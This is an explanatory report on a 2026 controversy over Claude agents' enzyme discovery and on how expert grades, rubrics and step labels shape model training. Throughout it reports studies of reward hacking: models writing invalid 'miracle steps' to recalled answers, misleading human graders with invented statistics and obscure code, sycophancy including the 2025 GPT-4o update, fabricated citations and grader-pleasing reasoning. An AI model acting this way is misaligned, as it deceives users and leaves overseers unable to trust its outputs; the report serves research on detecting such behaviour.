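Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them in many laboratory techniques. Anthropic set Claude agents to look for unusual ones in public genetic data. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20. One of the 20 was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme is next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. This row resembles the repeats of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system on which modern gene editing is based.

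Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced the result on 23 September and said that the company's scientists had given "only high-level direction". Nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzyme system announced as Claude's discovery. Mestre had worked on the same system for four years, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). The Copenhagen team had not published the work, but had often used Claude and shared important findings with it. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" and suspected that the team's work had played a part. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic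 had suggested.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team had no access to them, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic also writes in its paper that the records of the agents' sessions show Claude finding the family by reading the sequences.

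Mestre was as well placed as anyone to judge the resemblance, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's account of it. The cause of the resemblance is harder to establish. The Copenhagen team's use of Claude shows that its findings reached Anthropic's systems, but not that they reached the model's training data or the people who directed the search. The two teams may also have found the same thing independently, since the viruses' DNA was in databases that anyone could search and the repeats are striking once someone looks at them. Two teams describing the same real object is weaker evidence of borrowing than two proofs using the same arbitrary labels.

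The signals inside Mythos 5 don't settle the question either. They help explain how the model could notice repeated DNA, but a model that had already learned that these repeats were interesting would also need to detect them. The session records are more useful for checking Mestre's main suspicion because they should contain the instructions people gave the agents. An outside biologist who read all of them could judge whether "high-level direction" is a fair description, but the records would not show why the scientists chose to search for reverse transcriptases.

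Only Anthropic, or an auditor with access to its records, can check whether the Copenhagen team's conversations entered the training data. Without consulting those records, Anthropic could give the same search to a version of Claude whose training ended before the team first discussed the enzymes with Claude. If the older model also picked out this family, the conversations were not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be inconclusive, because the older model might just be weaker.

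## Turning expert grades into training

An expert can take hours to trace one answer to its origin, and a training run produces far too many answers to trace them all. Developers therefore have to rely on the grades to discourage recall where they want reasoning. This works only if recalled answers score lower than derived ones, which depends largely on how the experts record their judgement.

### What each kind of grade rewards

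| What experts provide | What training makes more likely | Does a recalled answer earn as much as a derived one? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The expert's own text | The model can match the text by memorising it |
| Preference comparisons | Answers that graders choose | Yes, unless graders notice and object |
| Reference answers for a final-answer check | Any text that ends with the right answer | Yes |
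| Step labels | Derivations without a step that graders reject | Yes, if the written steps are sound |
| Rubrics | Answers that meet the criteria | It depends on the criteria |

When a model is trained on expert demonstrations, the penalty for each token of the expert's answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. It is the same whether the model reaches 99% by learning the expert's method or by memorising the expert's text.

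Training on preference comparisons rewards a model for whatever graders like. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on comparisons tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A recited textbook proof is usually well organised, so it may score higher than a clumsier proof that the model worked out for itself.

Final-answer checks can favour recall over derivation. Developers often use them with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. It recalls the right answer in 12 attempts, and in the other four it tries to derive the answer but makes a mistake. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.75.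 The recalled answers score 0.25 above the average and the attempted derivations 0.75 below it, so training makes recall more likely and derivation less likely. If all 16 answers were right, they would all equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained with a final-answer reward. In some solutions with correct answers, the model wrote several invalid or disconnected steps and then abruptly produced the right result, a jump they call a miracle step. One problem was to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair without giving a reason, checked it only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

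To test for recall, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flawed derivations. On one of the four tests, AIME 2024, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Stored answers probably contributed, but Mang and colleagues stress that the link is a correlation. The model could also do well on this test when an answer is easy to estimate.

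### Step labels

A step label should expose a miracle step, because a grader who reads the derivation line by line will notice that the result doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared this kind of grading with final-answer checks on school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

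The results below are for a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Either a reward model or a vote among the final answers then selected one solution.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Flawed derivations among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Demonstrations with full working | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Demonstrations | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
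| Demonstrations | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained only on final answers had far more flawed derivations. The best earlier system had flaws in 14.0% of its right answers, so 3.4% was a large improvement, but the system that achieved it used no step labels. Its reward model learned only from whether final answers were right, yet Uesato and colleagues found that such a model's scores matched the step labels better than the final answers. The differences among the last four rows are too small to mean much. The 3.4% is an average over two raters, and it would be 0% if a flaw counted only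 when both saw it, or 6.8% if one was enough.

A year later, OpenAI collected far more labels on harder, competition-style problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

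The labels were used to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole answer. It rates a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. When this model chose among many attempts by a version of GPT-4, it picked a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems. On more than 200 exam questions, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. These questions were released after the training data was compiled, so the model could not have memorised them.

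Lightman and colleagues' experiment shows that step labels help to select answers. It does not show that the labels teach a model to reason, because the researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They deliberately showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, an efficient way to find mistakes because each of these solutions had to contain one. But only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in the right answer, so labellers saw few flawed derivations that reached the right answer, which is the case that matters most for detecting recall.

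Later work showed how common that case is on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set for error detectors, people found a flawed step in 3.5% of the right answers to school problems but in 51.8% of the right answers to the hardest olympiad-level problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that every process reward model then openly available, except their own, caught fewer than half of these flaws. A model trained on OpenAI's labels caught 38%.

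Most of those models had learned from automatic labels. A common method has a model continue from each step eight times and labels the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. This can label a false step correct when the model has memorized the answer, because the model may reach that answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels. The error-finding score below combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

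| Source of step labels | Training samples | Error-finding score | Right answers when choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| An AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The human labels were by far the best for finding errors, although there were fewer of them. But they came last on choosing correct final answers, so a developer who tested only that would have picked the labels that were worst for finding flawed derivations. Zhang and colleagues got better results from automatic labels by keeping only the solutions where the AI judge and the continuations agreed on the location of the error.

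Work from 2026 still finds human labels useful. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that finds errors better than an ordinary process reward model, but not as well as a model trained on large-scale step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that automatic labels can be worse than human ones.

On the other hand, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer is right. The model gets better at checking steps as a by-product, much as in the 2022 experiment. This works when the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. A recalled answer is right whether or not the steps are valid, so the method seems least suited to recalled answers, which are the ones experts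 most need to check.

Human labels have the same weakness in a milder form. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of process reward models in logic and science, three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. The researchers discarded about 15% of the data, including solutions with wrong answers in which the annotators had found no mistake. A wrong answer shows that the annotators missed something, but there is no such sign when they miss a flaw in a solution with a right answer.

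Developers have also become wary of using step scores as the only reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained directly against a process reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's quirks. One alternative in the survey, Posterior GRPO, rewards good reasoning about a programming task only if the finished program is correct. This avoids rewarding plausible steps that produce a faulty program, but it also withholds the reward from a good method if one slip makes the program incorrect.

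### The rubric reward

A rubric can reward the answer, the steps and anything else an expert cares about. The formula in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives positive weights to desired properties and negative weights to faults:

reward = (weights of desired properties present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

The minus signs are dropped before adding, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers has these criteria:

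- Gives 2,500 (weight 5).
- Every step follows from true statements (weight 3).
- Relies on a false statement (weight −2).

The lucky errors answer from earlier reaches 2,500 from a false total, so it meets the first criterion but misses the second and has the fault. Its reward is

(5 + 0 + 0) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5

Other formulas give the same response a different reward. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) subtracts the penalty for faults from the points earned and divides by the total positive weight, which gives (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed fault cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria, so this response would get no credit for its final answer of 2,500.

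A blank answer scores 0.2 under the first formula, because it avoids the fault, and 0 under the *Autorubric* formula. This difference matters less in GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same question, and the two formulas usually rank those answers identically. The rankings can differ when a score is negative, because Rao and Callison-Burch raise negative scores to zero. An answer with the fault and nothing else then scores the same as a blank one, so training does not reward leaving the fault out.

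Gunjal and colleagues point out that a final-answer check is a rubric with one criterion. The rubric above is similar, because half of its weight is on the number.

### Writing criteria that credit a derivation

The rubric can be rewritten so that most of the credit depends on the working:

- Correctly finds the average of the numbers, the total of each pair or an equivalent result by another method (weight 4).
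- Every step follows from true statements (weight 3).
- Gives 2,500 (weight 1).
- Relies on a false statement (weight −2).

| Answer | Reward under the original rubric | Reward under the new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Recited proof | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lucky errors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Decorated number | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miscount | 0 | 0.4 |

Under the new rubric, the miscount, which had a good method and one slip, scores higher than the lucky errors. But the recited proof and the decorated number still get full marks, and no rewording of the rubric would change that while the question stays the same.

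*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) pairs each training prompt with a version in which one relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age, and gives each version its own rubric. A model that gives the same advice for a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old then loses credit wherever the right advice differs. The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, by 6 to 20 points over training with an ordinary rubric judge. It also changes several other things, so the full gain can't be attributed to the pairs.

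The wording of each criterion also matters. If a criterion says that the answer "considers" the patient's location, a remark that guidelines vary by region might satisfy it. A criterion that says the answer "asks for the patient's location" is much harder to satisfy by accident. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) similarly require criteria to check for the correct value of a blood test instead of a mention of it. If a conclusion is debatable, the criterion should check the reasoning instead.

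For mathematics, Mang and colleagues asked for criteria that require an explicit link between one step and the next, a check that each operation is allowed, and a general argument where a few examples would not be enough. The criteria also had to accept any valid method, so that a model would not lose credit for departing from the reference solution. Each requirement should have its own criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in about a third of the cases where AI judges wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

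One sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues gives credit for both derivation and legitimate recall. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because a rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 3 for showing the calculation, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial and 5 for recommending 150. Minor criteria bring the total to 23. An answer that stated only the right dose would get 6 points (5 for the dose and 1 for avoiding a pitfall), or about 0.26 under the scoring formula above.

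No criterion requires an answer to show how to get from 780 to 150, because the reference answer doesn't show this either. Physicians are expected to know it. An expert writing a rubric should decide which parts of the answer are expected knowledge and require a derivation only for the rest.

A simple way to test a criterion is to delete the required content from a good answer and grade it again. Fan and Yoon did this with 1,000 answers, leaving the generic statements around the deleted part. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the missing content 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. The test can't show whether the criterion or the judge caused the error, but a human expert could repeat it on a few answers before training starts. For a derivation, the expert would delete the working and leave the conclusion.

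Criteria of this kind can change what a model learns. When Mang and colleagues replaced their final-answer reward with a rubric reward, the number of miracle steps in the model's right answers fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had a right answer and a sound derivation rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote longer derivations with more room for slips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, wrote the rubrics and judged the final solutions, which might have favoured the rubric-trained model, but the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones and found no such preference.

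### HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. HealthBench also has 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians used these to grade models' responses, so their agreement with each other can be measured.

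In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, in which 186 physicians answered yes or no to whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. Since nearly all cases had two graders, these figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.36, about the same as for the annotators who judged whether models' reasoning was coherent.

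Most of the disagreement between physicians was specific to a particular response and criterion, and it was concentrated in responses of middling quality. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would not help much. Which criterion they were applying explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so a few badly written criteria were not the main cause either.

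Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that a developer can address. Missing context or an ambiguous question raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of about 2.5. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, this would raise the figure to 39%. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge had no such effect, perhaps because physicians agree about what is uncertain. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

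Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare rubrics with demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on about 3,500 of the benchmark's conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
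| Rubrics written by an AI system without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by an AI system with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics beat the demonstrations by 14 points, but the test is also scored with physicians' rubrics, so the models trained on rubrics had been trained for this kind of scoring. On a multiple-choice science test, training with rubrics beat training with an AI judge's overall score by at most 7% in relative terms. The last two rows suggest that an expert's reference answer can be nearly as useful as an expert's rubric if a capable model turns it into criteria.

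### What demonstrations and reinforcement learning teach

Demonstrations can teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to other questions it could previously answer correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the new facts.

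An expert who writes a demonstration usually knows things that the model does not. If the expert jumps to a decisive step without explaining it, the model may learn to write such steps without any basis. This inference goes beyond the experiment, which used one-line facts instead of derivations, but it is a good reason for experts to write out their working.

Chu and colleagues made a broader claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on demonstrations. One of their tasks was a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, 9, 3 and 2 add up to 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule, where one solution is (13 − 9) × 3 × 2.

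The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, was also small and open. In the text version of the game, more training on demonstrations reduced its success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. Rewarding right answers apparently taught the model something more flexible than the demonstrated solutions did. But the model still failed most of the time, and reinforcement learning worked only after some training on demonstrations had taught the model the required format.

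Later work challenged both halves of the title. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin and colleagues returned to the card game and argued that the demonstrations had failed because the instructions never varied, so training never required the model to use them. With varied instructions and demonstrations that included the reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. The training seemed to make existing solutions more likely instead of adding new ones.

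These results suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the choice between the two methods. Demonstrations that cover only one kind of question and give answers without reasoning encourage memorisation, as does rewarding only the final answer on questions the model has already seen. Experts can help by varying the questions and instructions and including the reasoning.

### Random rewards and memorised benchmarks

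Experiments with meaningless rewards provide evidence that training can bring out what a model has already stored. Mahmoud and colleagues cite them as a warning that a higher score after training need not reflect better ability. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

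A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability or the answers. Shao and colleagues pointed to this model's habit of writing computer code while solving problems, and it is more accurate when it does. Training made the habit more frequent because the algorithm tends to strengthen what a model already does often, even when the rewards are random.

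*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offered another explanation, that the model had memorised the test. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. It could not exactly complete any of the problems on a test released after the model. The researchers then created arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not.

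The two explanations could both be true, since a model may have a useful habit and also have memorized answers. But the test on new problems shows why developers' choice of questions matters when they judge a training method. On MATH-500, a method could seem to teach reasoning when it had mainly made the model more likely to produce memorized answers.

This concern applies to much of the research on rubrics, which relies on small open models because they take little compute to train. Fan and Yoon, Gunjal and colleagues, Mang and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues all used Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in their main experiments. Mang and colleagues tested theirs on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which were both public before the model came out. Stored answers may have raised the model's scores, but they don't easily explain why the rubric reward did better than the final-answer reward,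 since both versions started from the same model.

A developer can check for this by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and testing both copies on new questions. In the MATH-500 experiment, random rewards accounted for 21.4 points of the 29.1-point gain, so correct rewards can explain at most 7.7 points. The same comparison would show how much of a model's gain came from its experts' grades and how much would have occurred if nobody had read the answers.

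## When the model learns to satisfy the grader

A model trained on grades can score higher without improving in the way developers intended, because graders overlook some faults and favor some features that have little to do with quality. Researchers call this reward hacking. One example is a recalled answer with a convincing derivation attached. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another, in which models trained on step scores learned to write steps that a reward model scores as sound but that have no functional connection to the final answer.

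### How training enlarges a blind spot

If one exam answer in 20 has a fault that the grader can't see, only about one grade in 20 is wrong. In training, the grades also change what the model writes next, so the share of faulty answers can grow.

The InstructGPT objective described earlier, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the old model, has an exact solution:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

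Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the answers with the hidden fault read more smoothly than the others and earn a reward higher by 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, and their share rises from 5% to 28%. If β is 0.25, which means a weaker penalty for drifting, their share rises from 5% to 74%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to prove when training makes a bad habit more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general recipe behind InstructGPT.) The old model must already show the habit in some of its answers, and the habit must be more common among its high-reward answers than among its answers overall.

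They also show that average rewards can mislead. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are sound and get a reward of 1, 9% have an obvious fault and get 0, and 1% have a fault so well hidden that they get 3. Faulty answers average only 0.3, so the reward seems to favour sound answers. With gentle training (β = 2), the faulty share falls from 10% to 8%. With hard training (β = 1/3), it rises to 82%, and nearly all of those answers have the hidden fault. A model can therefore improve at first and then get worse under the same grader, as happened in several of the experiments below.

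None of this requires the model to know that it has a grader. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for the special case in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew were easy to cheat. They found reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of the attempts, yet on many of their standard alignment tests the model scored about as well as before.

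### More approval, but no more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration with human graders. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' choices between chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B against a simulated grader. Graders in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so the simulated grader rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

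Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after the reinforcement learning.

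| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong outputs that graders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since the graders only had to pick one of two answers. The graders had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled graders far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards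 caused the problem.

The graders' comments show why they accepted wrong outputs. The earlier question-answering model sometimes argued for option A and then chose option B, which is easy to catch. The later model was consistent and made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing. One grader agreed with its answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

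The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. Wrong programs often passed every test a grader wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong and passed 58.3%, but it was tidy enough for graders to find the mistake.

Training had removed the signs that graders checked first. The same could happen with derivations. If graders always penalize an abrupt jump to the answer, a model may learn either to derive the answer or to fill the gap with plausible text.

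### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found major bugs in its code. The question-answering model had received only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward models had not received the passages at all, so training could teach the model little except how to sound persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models stuck to a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

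They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used Llama 3.1 with the shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the original result seems fragile in more than one way. They had the resources to repeat only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

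The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who say that cutting texts short is common where computing power is limited, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulated graders with no time to check a long text. The second argument is partly convincing, because a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the graders had three. But even in three minutes a person can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do without the passage.

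The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary training on human judgements makes models misleading, at least for question answering. The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The measurements of the graders are also still valid. Hurried readers approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, whatever made the model persuasive.

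Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study with expert graders or a frontier model. Wen and colleagues list the narrow range of graders' ability as a limitation. Experts with enough time would probably do better than the Upwork graders, but how much better is unknown.

### Agreement, length and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. To measure how often rewards favour it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced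 it on the others.

A mild preference among graders for agreeing replies doesn't always have this effect. The Bradley-Terry formula also takes account of how lopsided each choice is, so firm rejection of the worst replies can offset a mild preference elsewhere. Suppose 60% of graders prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The formula turns these shares into reward gaps of about +0.41 and −4.60, which average −0.09 across the ten pairs, so the reward slightly favours correction.

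Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt grades the answers, since that person may share the misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but experts who write questions and then grade the answers are in this position. Having a different expert grade the answers would be an easy precaution.

Longer and more confident answers also do better with graders. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose, and an experiment in which training on a website's upvotes produced longer answers of lower quality. AI judges have similar weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models fooled a small judge with very long replies, needless reassurance and repetition. After the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other tricks. Claude Opus 4.5, which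 wasn't used in the training, was harder to fool.

A grader who checks that every sentence is true can still be misled. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace experiment. After the assistant was trained on human feedback, paltering (misleading someone with true statements) did more harm, while vague wording did less.

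Models can also look reliable by citing sources. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models from different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the later models but not the base models. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, favored the later models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

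This fits reward hacking, which Naboulsi calls possible but not proven. If rewards were the cause, invented references should have increased most where the incentive to invent them was strongest, but they didn't. The later models may have just been following the request for citations. Either way, a grader who counts references without opening them will reward false ones, like the numbered proposition that ChatGPT attributed to Larry Guth in First Proof.

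### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. In a first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

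Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which generally looked good, and tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its own expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Despite the experts' subjective impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

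The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed. It does reveal a weakness in the checks. The user trial measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. The expert testers were the more independent check, but their verdict of "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a percentage. A form asking them whether the model had agreed with something false might have turned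 their unease into a number.

### False credit under a rubric

Rubrics ought to be harder to exploit than a grader's general impression. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong AI judge, then checked its answers with a panel of three models stronger than either judge (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

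Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | False credits in medicine | False credits in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

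Some of the rise may occur because a poor judge's random errors make up more of the new credits as real improvements run out. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

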